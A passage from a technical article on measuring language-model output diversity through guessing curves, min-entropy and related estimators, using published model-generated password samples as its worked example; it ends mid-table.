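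A researcher can therefore move a model's result anywhere from the value for raw strings down to zero by choosing broader classes. Results from different models or studies can be compared only if they use the same partition, or division of all possible outputs into classes. In practice, comparing two models means pooling their outputs and sorting them together, preferably without showing the judge which model wrote what. A judge who sees only one model's outputs might draw finer distinctions when they are all alike.

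Even when the same partition is applied to both models, it can favour one of them. Suppose model X always uses the same algorithm but writes it in eight equally likely ways, while model Y uses four equally likely algorithms and writes each in one way. Comparing strings gives 3 bits of diversity for X and 2 for Y, while comparing algorithms gives 0 for X and 2 for Y. Both results are correct, so it is best to report results at several levels of coarseness and say which level matters for the intended use.

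One level of grouping isn't always a coarser version of another. Grouping programs by output merges different algorithms that work, while grouping by algorithm merges working and broken versions of the same one. The merging result therefore doesn't apply between these two groupings, and switching from one to the other can raise or lower the entropy.

### A second curve for valid answers

A guessing curve over all outputs can make a model look varied because it makes many different mistakes. The remedy is to draw a second curve using only valid outputs. If V is the set of valid answers and v is their total probability, the second curve uses

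p(y | valid) = p(y) / v, for each y in V

A study should report the valid share v alongside the curve. Otherwise, a model that is right 1% of the time could appear ideal if its few correct answers were evenly spread.

In a made-up example, a problem has four correct answers. Before tuning, a model gives each correct answer with probability 0.1 and makes 600 different mistakes with probability 0.001 each. After tuning, it gives each correct answer with probability 0.24 and makes 40 different mistakes, still with probability 0.001 each.

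| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid share | 40% | 96% |
| Guesses to cover half of all outputs | 104 | 3 |
| The same, in bits | 7.7 | 2.1 |
| Guesses to cover half of valid outputs | 2 | 2 |
| The same, in bits | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first curve falls by more than 5 bits at this success rate, but the model's correct answers are no less varied. Karouzos and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they try to separate a drop in errors from a real loss of diversity.

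Shypula and colleagues found that, in one comparison, counting only valid outputs reversed the result. They sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks and counted a program as valid if it ran on every test without an error and returned something. On a score that combined validity with variety in behaviour, models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 2.5 standard deviations higher than SFT models. Among valid programs alone, their outputs were about 3.1 standard deviations less varied than those of the SFT models. Their combined score was higher because they produced many more valid programs, even though those programs repeated one another more often.

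In the same data, the result depended on how coarsely outputs were grouped. When the team pooled all preference-tuned models and compared their valid programs with those of SFT models, the tuned models' programs were clearly less varied in behaviour, but there was no clear difference in how much their wording or syntax varied.

Validity is easy to check for some tasks but requires judgement for others. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had a language model score short texts from 1 to 10 and counted a text as valid if it scored at least 9. These verdicts matched human ones 80.9% of the time. A different threshold would change both the share of valid texts and the second curve, so the threshold needs to be the same for every model.

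### Order errors and shape errors

Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the distinction between valid and invalid outputs to study why 14 language models lack variety. They describe two kinds of error in a model's next-token probabilities. In an order error, the model ranks an invalid token above a valid one. In a shape error, it gives too much probability to some valid tokens and too little to others. Ideally, each token's probability would be proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it, which would make all valid answers equally likely. That target is sensible when the user asks for a random number, but not for most questions.

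To measure both errors exactly, the team used tasks with a known set of valid answers. One asked for a random US state, which has 50 valid answers. Another asked for two, three or four random digits, which have 100, 1,000 and 10,000 valid sequences. A harder version restricted the sum of the digits. They calculated the exact probability of each valid answer at different temperatures. From these probabilities they computed the share of outputs that were valid and a diversity score, which is 1 when all valid answers are equally likely.

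An unusual cutoff separates order errors from shape errors. At each step it keeps as many top-ranked tokens as there are valid ones, without using information about which tokens are valid. If the model has made no order errors, this keeps exactly the valid tokens, and raising the temperature can then even out their probabilities. For US states, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a perfect score of 1 for both validity and diversity this way. The model had ranked the valid options above the invalid ones, so its lack of variety came from shape errors. Ordinary cutoffs failed because they were set without information about where the valid options ended.

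The special cutoff often came close to a perfect score across four model families when the digits were unrestricted, but it fell short when their sum was restricted, which suggests order errors. The result for restricted sums is less certain because the paper describes the task as reaching an exact sum, while the printed prompt specifies a sum of "at most" the target. If the scoring required the exact sum, it counted some correct replies to the prompt as invalid.

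Shape errors alone can greatly reduce diversity. The team proved a limit for models that rank every valid token above every invalid one but whose probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. For three random digits with a valid share of at least 99%, their formula caps the diversity score at about 0.18 at any temperature, and each further digit lowers the cap. With three digits, the most common sequence has at least 5.2% of the valid probability, so the min-entropy of the valid answers is at most 4.3 bits, compared with 10 bits for a uniform choice.

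Order errors are easier to find in open-ended writing. The team forced a model to continue a story that began with "In" using tokens from far down its ranking, and had the judge score the results. With the token ranked 43rd, the opening became "Inedible" and the story scored 8, just below the threshold. With the token ranked 35,007th, the story was set in Darth Vader's castle and scored 10. Any cutoff by rank that keeps the higher-scoring story would also keep the one that fell below the threshold.

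To see how much variety such cutoffs lose, the researchers sampled the first two tokens only from those they had found to be valid, then let the model continue normally. With this method, the average distance between embeddings of the outputs was 0.40. The best ordinary cutoff with a valid share of at least 80% reached 0.33, and sampling without a cutoff reached 0.25. The results varied widely, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than it looks from the averages.

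The two errors affect guessing curves differently. If a model named all 50 states equally often, the valid-only curve would be flat at 5.6 bits. A shape error lowers the left end of the curve because the first few guesses cover more of the valid answers. The curve then rises as the guesses reach rarer states. A higher temperature raises the left end but usually reduces the share of valid answers.

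An order error alone doesn't change the valid-only curve, because that curve leaves out invalid answers. In the curve over all outputs, it can put invalid answers among the guesser's early guesses. It also makes cutoffs more damaging, because a cutoff strict enough to remove the invalid answers also removes the valid answers ranked below them, which lowers the right end of the valid-only curve.

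## Estimating guessability from samples, with model-written passwords as the example

Sorting outputs into answer classes defines a correct guess, but a guessing curve also requires the probability of each class. With most models, a researcher can only estimate these probabilities by running the prompt many times and counting the results. The estimates are good for common answers but poor for rare ones, so a small sample can make a varied model look nearly as predictable as a repetitive one.

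Irregular's password test is a convenient example because each exact string is its own answer class. The list that Irregular published for Claude Opus 4.6 contains 30 different passwords from 50 runs of the prompt "Please generate a password.":

| Passwords | Times each appeared | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` | 18 | 36% |
| 3 others | 2 | 12% in total |
| 26 others | 1 | 52% in total |

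A coding agent wrote the test script and set the temperature to 0.7, which the company's staff noticed only later. Each run was a separate conversation, which matters more because almost every method below assumes independent draws. When a model writes several passwords in one reply, the earlier ones can influence the later ones and make repeats less likely.

### Plug-in estimates and their ceiling

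The simplest method, plug-in estimation, puts the sample shares into the formulas as if they were the true probabilities. For the Claude passwords, this gives a min-entropy of −lg 0.36, or about 1.5 bits. The first four guesses cover 24 of the 50 passwords, a success rate of 48%, which corresponds to an effective key length of about 3.1 bits.

The sample size puts a ceiling on plug-in estimates. In a sample of K outputs, the most common answer appears at least once, so its share is at least 1/K and the estimated min-entropy is at most lg K, which is 4 bits for 16 outputs and 5.6 bits for 50. The ceiling applies to the whole guessing curve, since the sample contains at most K different answers.

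The ceiling affects varied models most. Suppose a base model has 1,024 equally likely answers to a prompt, and the tuned version gives one answer half the time. Their min-entropies are 10 bits and 1 bit, so tuning removed 9 bits. If a researcher draws 16 samples from the base model, all 16 will be different 89% of the time, which gives an estimate of 4 bits. The tuned model will give its most common answer about eight times, for an estimate of about 1 bit. The measured loss is 3 bits, a third of the true loss. Sixteen samples per prompt is realistic, since Karouzos and colleagues used that many for their similarity scores.

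Bonneau examined the same bias by recalculating the metrics on larger and larger samples of the Yahoo data. The min-entropy and the success rate for ten guesses stabilized quickly. The work factor for guessing a quarter of accounts stabilized once the sample reached about 4 million passwords. Shannon entropy and mean guesswork were still rising at 69 million.

The bias depends on the number of samples, K, so a comparison between two models needs the same K for each. This doesn't remove the bias from the comparison, because the bias is larger for the more varied model.

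### How far along the curve the counts are reliable

If an answer appears f times in a sample, the estimate of its share has a relative standard error of roughly 1/√f. This is about 10% for an answer seen 100 times and 50% for one seen four times. For very common answers the error is a little smaller, √((1 − p)/f), where p is the answer's share.

Claude's most common password appeared 18 times, so the estimate of its share has a relative standard error of about 19%. A 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 23% to 51%, which puts the min-entropy between about 1.0 and 2.1 bits. Even the upper figure is far too low for a secure password.

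The same formula gives the sample size for a chosen precision. To estimate min-entropy with a standard error of 0.1 bits, a researcher needs about 208 · (1 − p)/p runs, where p is the probability of the top answer. That is around 370 runs if p is 36%, but around 20,000 if p is 1%. Bonneau gives a similar figure, about 16,000 passwords, for the top Yahoo password, which 1.08% of users chose.

Further along the curve, errors in many rare answers combine, and no simple formula gives the combined error. Bonneau measured it by drawing 1,000 random samples of 524,288 passwords from the Yahoo data and comparing each with the full collection. When he stopped the curve at passwords that appeared at least six times, the estimated work factor was 0.16 to 0.18 bits too low. With a minimum of eight, it was 0.10 to 0.13 bits too low. He chose six and used plug-in estimates only up to the total share of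 accounts whose passwords met this minimum, which was only 16% even with half a million passwords.

The minimum of six appearances is a rule of thumb for passwords, and nobody has shown that it holds for model outputs. In Irregular's sample, only one password appeared six times or more, so under this rule the curve would stop at 36%. Including the three passwords that appeared twice would extend it to 48%, but any of them could easily have appeared once, or four times, in another 50 runs.

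For the rest of the Yahoo curve, Bonneau fitted a distribution that linguists use for rare words. Estimates from half a million passwords agreed with those from the full data to within 1 bit at every success rate, although a goodness-of-fit test firmly rejected the distribution. Researchers have even less reason to assume a particular distribution for model outputs, and they can usually run the model more times instead.

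### The probability of answers nobody has seen

A sample's missing mass is the total probability of all answers that haven't appeared in it. The Good–Turing method estimates this as the share of outputs in the sample whose answer appears exactly once. This works because an output set aside at random can stand in for the next run, and its answer is missing from the remaining outputs exactly when it appeared only once in the full sample.

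In Irregular's sample, 26 of the 50 passwords appeared only once, so the missing mass is about 52%. A guesser who tried all 30 published passwords would guess a newly generated one about 48% of the time. With so few runs, this estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more. In the full Yahoo sample, the share seen only once was 42.5% according to Bonneau's paper, not the "more than half" mentioned earlier.

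Good–Turing estimates only the total probability of the unseen passwords. That 52% could be spread over a hundred passwords or a hundred billion, and the work factor at a 75% success rate would be very different in each case. Bonneau notes that no known method can find the number of possible answers without assuming something about the shape of the distribution.

### Testing a guess list on fresh samples

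A plug-in curve uses the same outputs twice, first to make the list of guesses and then to test it. An answer that was common in the sample by chance gets a high place on the list and also counts as a success. Murray and Malone measured this effect in *Exploring the Impact of Password Dataset Distribution on Guessing* (2018). They drew a sample of 100,000 RockYou passwords and used its 10,000 most common passwords as guesses. These covered 27.5% of that sample but only 17.1% of a fresh sample of the same size. The full list of 82,479 different passwords covered 100% of its own sample and 23% of the fresh one.

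The remedy is to make the list from one part of the data and test it on another. Blocki and Liu (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*, turned this into a lower bound on the success rate λ_G, the chance that an ideal guesser succeeds within G guesses:

1. Split the sample at random into two parts, and let d be the size of the second.
2. Rank the answers in the first part by how often they appear, and keep the top G as the guess list.
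3. Count how many of the d outputs in the second part are on the list, and call this number h.
4. Choose an acceptable risk of error, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true success rate is at least h/d − √(ln(1/δ)/(2d)).

The ideal guesser's list contains the G most probable answers, so no other list of the same length can have a higher success rate on average. The list from the first part is probably not ideal, but this can only make the bound too low. The last term allows for chance variation in the second part. At 95% confidence, this term is 12 percentage points for 100 test outputs, 4 points for 1,000 and about 1 point for 10,000.

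The plug-in estimate provides the upper bound. The G most common answers in a sample always cover at least as much of it as the G truly most probable answers do. Adding √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) to the estimate, where N is the size of the whole sample, allows for sampling error, so the true success rate exceeds the result with probability at most δ.

Irregular's passwords show how much using the same data to choose and score guesses can distort a curve. The first 25 of the 50, in published order, contain 14 different passwords. The plug-in curve for those 25 gives a success rate of 44% for one guess and 100% for 14. On the last 25, the top guess matches seven passwords, or 28%, and the other 13 guesses match none, even though one of them appeared twice in the first 25.

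With 25 test outputs, the margin is 24 points, so the lower bound at 95% confidence is below 4%. The margin is wider than necessary because Blocki and Liu derive it from a general inequality. An exact binomial calculation on the same seven hits gives a lower bound of 14%. The upper bound for one guess, using all 50 runs, is 53%. The earlier interval of 23% to 51% is narrower because it uses all 50 runs and treats the most common password as if it had been chosen in advance. That shortcut is fairly safe here, since this password appeared nine times as often as any other. It would be much less safe if several answers were nearly tied.

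Irregular also ran the prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0, the highest that Claude allows, and these runs can serve as a second test. Four of the ten outputs matched passwords from the main test's list of 30, including two that matched the most common one. The company concluded that the distribution didn't seem significantly different from the one at 0.7. The data fit that conclusion, but ten runs are too few to establish it, because two matches out of ten are compatible with any true share for the most common password from about 3% to 56%.

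A lower bound of this kind stops rising once the list contains every answer in the first part. It levels off at roughly one minus the share of answers seen once, the same limit that Good–Turing gives. To get a higher bound, Blocki and Liu search all the distributions that could plausibly have produced the observed counts for the one with the lowest success rate. For RockYou, this raised the lower bound at 130 million guesses from 62.6% to 72.7%. If the draws weren't independent, the search may find no distribution that fits. That result could be a sign that, for example, a service had returned stored replies instead of generating new ones.

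### A cautious figure for the top answer

Engineers who certify hardware random-number generators have a similar problem, and their standard method needs only the count of the most common value. NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, replaces the observed share p̂ with the top of a confidence interval:

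p_u = min(1, p̂ + 2.576 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/(L − 1)))

Here L is the number of samples, and the estimated min-entropy is −lg p_u. In the standard's example, the most common value appears eight times in 20 draws. The plug-in estimate is 1.3 bits, while this method gives 0.55 bits. (The standard prints 0.5363 because of an arithmetic error. An errata list from NIST (2025) proposes 0.5518.) For Claude's passwords, p_u is 54%, so the estimate is 0.9 bits.

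This method has a lower ceiling than the plug-in estimate. If all K outputs are different, p_u is 3.576/K, so the estimate can never exceed lg K − 1.84, which is 2.2 bits for 16 samples and 3.8 bits for 50. Even these values are too high, because the formula uses an approximation that fails for very small counts. An exact calculation at the same confidence level shows that a model whose most likely answer has a probability of 38% would still produce that answer no more than once in about 1 of every 200 sets of 16 runs. Sixteen different outputs therefore support a lower bound of only about 1.4 bits at that confidence level.

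NIST's estimate of min-entropy is deliberately low, which suits someone who needs unpredictable outputs. To show convincingly that tuning made a model more predictable, a researcher needs an upper limit on the tuned model's min-entropy that is below a lower limit on the base model's. Relying on the tuned model's low estimate alone would exaggerate the loss of diversity.

The standard also warns that this method usually gives too high a figure when samples depend on one another. For such sources, it uses a set of estimators and takes the lowest result.

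### Estimating from token probabilities

When a model provides the probability of each token, a researcher can calculate the exact probability of any string instead of estimating it from counts, even if the string never appears in a sample. The sum of the probabilities of any G different strings is a lower bound on the success rate for G guesses, with no sampling error.

The scores have to describe the same distribution as the runs, so they must use the same temperature and cutoffs and include the end marker. Some services ignore the temperature a user requests, so a researcher should check this first. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, so one pass through the model won't give it. Access to token probabilities is often limited too. According to Irregular, Claude's interface returned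 none, and GPT-5.2's returned only the top five at each step.

A string's guess number depends on how many other strings are more probable, so the string's own probability isn't enough to determine it. Dell'Amico and Filippone's *Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* gives a way to estimate the guess number without listing all the more probable strings. The method draws n strings from the model and, for every drawn string β that is more probable than the target, adds 1/(n · p(β)). The total is an estimate of how many strings come before the target in the ideal guess list.

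The weights work because they cancel out how often each string turns up. A string with probability p appears about n · p times in the sample and contributes 1/(n · p) each time, so on average it adds one to the count. Suppose a model has four strings with probability 1/8 each, 256 strings with probability 1/1024 each, and a remaining quarter of its probability in much rarer strings, the most probable of which is the target. In 1,000 draws, about 500 come from the first group and add 0.008 each, for a total of 4. About 250 come from the second group and add 1.024 each, for a total of 256. The method therefore estimates that 260 strings precede the target, which is correct.

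The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of draws. Dell'Amico and Filippone found that 100 to 1,000 draws gave the right order of magnitude for password models, and 100,000 draws gave a relative error of about 1%. A researcher can store the draws' probabilities once, in sorted order, and then look up the guess number of any new string almost instantly. In earlier work by another team, a cluster of 64 computers took several days to simulate about 2^45 guesses, while this method handles passwords that would take 2^80. *Revisiting Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* (Stanek, 2024) proposes changes to improve the method's precision or speed.

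The method should suit language models even better than passwords. In password research, the model only approximates how human users choose passwords, so the result applies only to an attacker who guesses in that model's order. When the model itself produces the hidden answer, guessing in its order is ideal. A researcher could estimate the guess number of every output in a sample and plot the share of outputs with guess numbers up to G against G to get the guessing curve. This would work even if no two outputs were the same.

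An estimate that is good on average can still be wrong in a particular case. *Confident Monte Carlo*, by Liu, Blocki and Bai, describes a model in which the first string has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. A sample of about a thousand draws will almost never contain anything beyond the 20th string, so the estimated guess number of the millionth string will almost certainly be far too low. The paper's method adds upper and lower limits with a chosen level of confidence. On real password data, the original estimates usually fell within these limits up to around 10^20 guesses, and some were clearly wrong beyond that.

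### Strings are not answers

Token probabilities give the probability of a particular string, but most diversity questions are about classes of answers. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of every string in it, and there may be far too many strings to list. Suppose a model answers a question with metaphor A in 1,000 different wordings, each with probability 0.0004, and with metaphor B in a single wording with probability 0.1. Ranking by string puts B ahead of A, even though A is four times as likely as a class (0.4 versus 0.1).

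Adding up the probabilities of the known wordings of an answer gives only a lower bound on the answer's probability. The Monte Carlo method doesn't help, because its weights would require the probability of each class. The exceptions are tasks in which the opening of the output determines the class, such as a one-word reply or a multiple-choice letter. For an essay or a program, a researcher still has to draw samples, sort them into classes and count them.

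Even the most probable string can be hard to find. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and is roughly what a temperature of zero does, can miss it when the most probable first token leads to many continuations that are each improbable. Suppose a model starts with X 60% of the time and then picks evenly among ten endings, so each of those strings has a probability of 0.06. The other 40% of the time it starts with Y, and 90% of those strings end the same way, which gives that string a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding misses this string because it starts with X.

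The greedy string is still useful. Its probability can't exceed that of the most likely string, so the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability is an upper limit on the min-entropy of the strings. For Claude, the greedy string happened to be the most common password too. All ten of Irregular's runs at a temperature of 0 produced the string that had appeared 18 times in the main test.

### Why estimates for similar passwords range from 1 to 100 bits

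Published figures for the strength of these passwords differ enormously, mostly because they measure different things.

| Method | Model | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Strength meter | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 100 |
| Shannon entropy added up by character position | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 27 |
| Shannon entropy added up along one response | GPT-5.2 | about 20 |
| Work factor at a success rate of 48%, plug-in | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.1 |
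| Min-entropy, plug-in | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Min-entropy, NIST method | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 |

A strength meter scores a single password with no information about its source. KeePass and similar tools check for dictionary words and common human patterns. Claude's strings contain none, so they score close to a random string. For 16 characters from a set of 70, that is 16 × 6.13, or about 98 bits. This estimate is reasonable if the attacker doesn't know that people use chatbots to generate passwords. An attacker who does know can try Claude's most common password first, which adds only one guess to the attack.

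Irregular's figure of 27 bits comes from the 50 published passwords. The company calculated the Shannon entropy of the characters in each position (2.08 bits for the first) and added up the results. This would be right if the characters were independent, but they are far from it. All 26 passwords that begin with a capital G continue with the same seven characters, `7$kL9#m`. The third position still adds about 1.1 bits to the total, although someone who knows that the first letter is G has nothing left to guess there.

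Treating each password as a whole gives a plug-in Shannon entropy of 4.0 bits for the same sample. This is too low, since a plug-in estimate from 50 samples can't exceed 5.6 bits. The true Shannon entropy is probably between 4 and 27 bits, and this sample can't narrow that range much.

The 20-bit figure is for a different model, GPT-5.2. Irregular asked the model for a password, took the first one in its reply, which had 20 characters, and looked up the probabilities of the top five options for each character. Irregular then treated everything else as a sixth option, calculated the entropy for each character and added up the results. The first character had 2.19 bits, and most of the later ones had less than 1.

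This method does account for the links between characters, because every probability depends on what came before. The average of these sums over many responses would be the true Shannon entropy, apart from a small loss from merging the remaining options. The sum here comes from only one response, and a slightly unusual one, since it began with a capital V while the model gave a lowercase v a higher probability.

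Irregular says that a 20-bit password takes about a million guesses. By the same rule, Claude's passwords, at 27 bits, would take about 134 million, yet the first guess works roughly a third of the time. This doesn't undermine the company's practical advice, because its entropy figures understate how bad the passwords are, but the difference is serious for measuring diversity.

### Passwords that almost never repeat

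GPT-5.2's guessability is harder to estimate from samples. The model usually offered several passwords per reply, 135 in all over 50 runs, and Irregular listed the first from each reply. Of these 50 passwords, one appears twice and the rest appear once. The plug-in min-entropy is 4.6 bits, close to the ceiling of 5.6 for a sample of this size, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 96%. Irregular tested Gemini 3 Flash in the same way and got 50 different passwords, which puts its plug-in min-entropy at the ceiling. From counts alone, both models look about as varied as a sample of 50 can show.

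The lists look quite different to a human reader. Of GPT-5.2's passwords, 44 begin with a lowercase v, and 20 begin with the same seven characters, `vQ7!mZ2`. Choosing seven characters at random from a set of 70 would allow about 8 trillion different openings. Of Gemini's passwords, 41 begin with K or k. The strings are new combinations of familiar pieces, so a guesser who only copies earlier passwords will miss them, but one who has learned how the pieces fit together may guess them.

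Password researchers have built such guessers for years. Rule-based programs such as Hashcat and John the Ripper take dictionary words and apply typical changes, such as swapping letters for digits. Statistical guessers learn from leaked passwords which characters or patterns tend to follow others. *PassGPT+* (2026) starts with a language model pretrained on ordinary text and trains it further on leaked passwords. On the RockYou data, it did significantly better than the earlier PassGPT, which was trained only on passwords.

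The bound from Blocki and Liu also applies to these guessers. A researcher can train any guessing program on the first part of a sample, use it to generate G guesses, and test them on the second part, with the same margin as before. The bound is still valid if the program guesses poorly, but it is looser.

A failed attack is poor evidence that outputs are hard to guess. On passwords leaked from the web-hosting company 000webhost, Blocki and Liu found that none of the leading programs they tried broke more than 14% within about 8.4 million guesses. Their lower bound showed that an ideal guesser would break at least 39% with the same number of guesses.

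If a language model's token probabilities are available, the model itself is the best source of structural guesses. Irregular didn't build a guesser of either kind, so nobody knows how many guesses GPT-5.2's passwords would really take. The patterns seem to extend beyond the test prompt. Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for `K7#mP9`, a common opening in passwords from two earlier Claude models, and for `k9#vL`, which is common in Gemini's, and found dozens of results.

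These results don't show that tuning caused the repetition, because Irregular tested only finished products and a base model might also repeat certain passwords. A fair test would be awkward to set up, since a base model may not treat the prompt as a request. One option is to choose a model family with public base and tuned versions, give both the same opening text, such as the start of a list of passwords, and compare how often each version produces its most common string over several hundred runs.

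## How guessing metrics compare with existing diversity metrics

Few researchers measure the diversity of text by counting guesses. In the 188 papers that Estève and colleagues reviewed, the most common measures were the number of distinct items (78 papers), the average distance between pairs (52), and the number of distinct items divided by the length of the text (43). Only 21 papers used an entropy measure. To tell from such work whether a model became easier to guess, readers need to know what affects each metric.

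### Metrics based on shared words

An n-gram is n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams, although some papers divide by the number of words instead. If a model writes "Time is a river" ten times, distinct-1 is 4/40, or 0.1.

The ratio falls as texts get longer, because words recur. A program that picks words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 has a distinct-1 of about 0.95 over 100 words and 0.63 over 1,000 words. Tuned models usually write longer answers than base models, as Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, point out, so distinct-n can fall after tuning for that reason alone. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for length by dividing the number of distinct words, D, by the number that random picking would produce:

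EAD = D / (V · (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C))

Here C is the total number of words and V is the vocabulary size. Both random texts now score about 1. The correction is only partial for real text because the formula assumes that all words are equally common. A simpler precaution is to cut all texts to the same length before comparing them.

BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many n-grams a text shares with a reference. Self-BLEU scores each of a model's outputs against the others and averages the results, so a higher score means more repetition.

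These metrics handle paraphrases badly. For *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowd workers wrote five responses to a prompt with content as different as possible, then chose one response and rephrased it five times. Metrics based on n-grams were poor at distinguishing the varied sets from the rephrased ones. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that metrics based on content were more reliable than metrics based on wording and often disagreed with them. Distinct-n can therefore rise after tuning while the variety of ideas falls.

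One advantage of n-gram metrics over guessing metrics that require an exact match is that they detect shared fragments. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's 50 passwords were different strings, but 20 began with the same seven characters. Distinct-n computed on characters would detect this repetition.

### Metrics based on meaning

Mean embedding distance is the average distance between the embeddings of two outputs. It reflects how far apart answers are in meaning, but it doesn't measure how concentrated the outputs are on a few answers. Suppose one model gives two answers equally often, and their embeddings are a distance of 1 apart. Another model gives 10,000 equally likely answers, all 0.5 apart. The mean distance between two independent outputs is about 0.5 for both models, but the min-entropy is 1 bit for the first and 13.3 bits for the second.

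The Vendi Score converts the similarities between outputs into an effective number of different outputs. A researcher fills a table with the similarity, from 0 to 1, between every pair of n outputs, divides each entry by n and calculates the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1. The score is 2 to the power of the Shannon entropy of those eigenvalues, in bits. Ten unrelated outputs score 10, and ten identical ones score 1. Five copies each of two unrelated answers score 2, but if the two answers have a similarity of 0.5, the score drops to about 1.75. The score can't exceed the number of outputs, so it has the same ceiling as the plug-in estimates.

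Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which is the Shannon entropy of answer classes. It is 0.47 bits in their example of a model that answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. Merging paraphrases into classes removes the main weakness of n-gram metrics, but semantic entropy still can't distinguish the two example distributions from earlier. It would be 6 bits for both A, which has one answer at probability 1/2 and 1,024 rare ones, and B, which has 64 equally likely answers.

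### Collision probability and Hill numbers

Collision probability is the chance that two independent outputs for one prompt are the same answer:

C = Σ pᵢ²

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides a model's collision probability by that of the people it should represent. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as those people do. Before any further training, three of the four instruction-tuned models in the paper had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 compared with respondents to large social surveys.

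Collision probability is easier to estimate than most of its rivals. If answer i appears fᵢ times among K outputs, the share of matching pairs is

Σ fᵢ(fᵢ − 1) / (K(K − 1))

This estimate is correct on average for any K if the outputs are independent. For Irregular's 50 Claude passwords, it is 312/2,450, or 12.7%. Srivastava (2026) notes in *Richness Is Not Evenness* that the estimate is no longer correct on average once converted to bits. With small samples, it is therefore safer to average the probabilities over many prompts before taking a logarithm.

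Collision probability, C, also gives limits for min-entropy. C is at least p₁², the chance that both outputs are the top answer, and at most p₁, so min-entropy lies between half of −lg C and −lg C. For the Claude passwords, −lg C is 3.0 bits, so the min-entropy should be between about 1.5 and 3.0 bits. The plug-in estimate was 1.5 bits, at the bottom of this range, because a single password accounts for nearly all of the matches.

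Skobelev and colleagues also define a graded version of collision probability, which is the average similarity of two independent outputs. If similarity is 1 minus embedding distance, this version equals 1 minus the mean embedding distance. Mean embedding distance is therefore related to collision probability, but it counts near matches as partial matches.

Ecologists usually convert such measures to Hill numbers, which give the number of equally common species that would have the same diversity. The Hill number of order q is:

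D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The Hill number of order q is D_q = 2^(H_q), where H_q is the Rényi entropy in bits. At order 0, it is the number of possible answers. At order 2, it is 1/C, and as q grows without limit it approaches 1/p₁, which is 2 to the power of the min-entropy. For distribution A, the Hill number falls from 1,025 at order 0 to 64 at order 1, 4 at order 2 and 2 in the limit. For B, it is 64 at every order.

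Ecology also had too many diversity measures, and Estève and colleagues quote a complaint from 1971 that species diversity had become a "nonconcept". The field has since moved towards Hill numbers, and some ecologists recommend plotting them over all values of the order q instead of choosing one. Min-entropy is the logarithm of the Hill number as q goes to infinity. Like a Hill number, Bonneau's effective key length gives the size of an equivalent uniform distribution.

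Hill numbers of different orders correspond to different measures of guessing effort. Arikan's upper bound on mean guesswork is the Hill number of order 1/2. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) uses order 2/3 for a quantum computer, whose search time grows with the square root of the guess number.

| Metric | Input | Unit | Responds most to | Similarity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
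| Distinct-n | Texts | Ratio | Rare n-grams | None |
| EAD | Texts and vocabulary size | Adjusted ratio | Rare words | None |
| Self-BLEU | Texts | Overlap, 0 to 1 | Common phrases | Built in (shared n-grams) |
| Mean embedding distance | Embeddings | Distance | Common answers | Required |
| Vendi Score | Similarities of all pairs | Effective number of outputs | Common and rare outputs | Required |
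| Semantic entropy | Class probabilities | Bits | Common and rare answers | Only to form classes |
| Collision probability | Class counts or probabilities | Probability | Common answers | Only to form classes |
| Hill number | Class counts or probabilities | Effective number of answers | Rare answers at low q, common ones at high q | Only to form classes |
| pass@k | Right or wrong verdicts | Probability | Total share of correct answers | None, but needs a checker |
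| Guessing curve | Class counts or probabilities | Guesses or bits at each success rate | Common answers on the left, rare ones on the right | Only to form classes |

### What a guessing curve adds and lacks

A guessing curve gives the probability of success for a given number of guesses. For distribution A, one guess succeeds half the time and 513 guesses succeed three quarters of the time. Pass@k is the only other metric in the table that gives a success probability for a given number of attempts, but it measures the chance of drawing a correct answer, not the chance of guessing what the model will say. A complete Hill profile contains the same information as a guessing curve, because either one determines the sorted list of probabilities. But papers usually report only two or three points on the profile, and a reader can't work out the success rate for ten guesses from those.

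A guessing curve gives no credit for partial similarity. If a model describes time as a river and the guess is "a stream", the guess counts as either right or wrong, depending on how the researcher grouped answers into classes. The Vendi Score and mean embedding distance don't require these classes. They suit questions about how monotonous a set of stories would feel to a reader, while a guessing curve suits questions about how often people will get the same answer.

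### A case where entropy orders disagree

A model's output can become more diverse by one measure while becoming less diverse by another. Srivastava showed this by repeatedly training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own output. In each of nine generations, the model wrote texts and was then trained on them. Srivastava varied the temperature used to write these texts and did five runs at each setting. To compare the first and last models, Srivastava had both write at a temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.95, then counted how often each word appeared.

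This study of word frequencies under self-training shows how much the choice of order can matter. It involves no preference tuning and doesn't measure the distribution of answers to a prompt, so it can't show whether tuned models' answers are easier to guess.

When the training texts came from a low temperature, such as 0.70, every order of Rényi entropy fell over the nine generations. At a high temperature, such as 1.25, every order rose. The change from loss to gain happened at a different temperature for each order:

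| Measure | Order | Turning point, texts of equal length | Turning point, first 13,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
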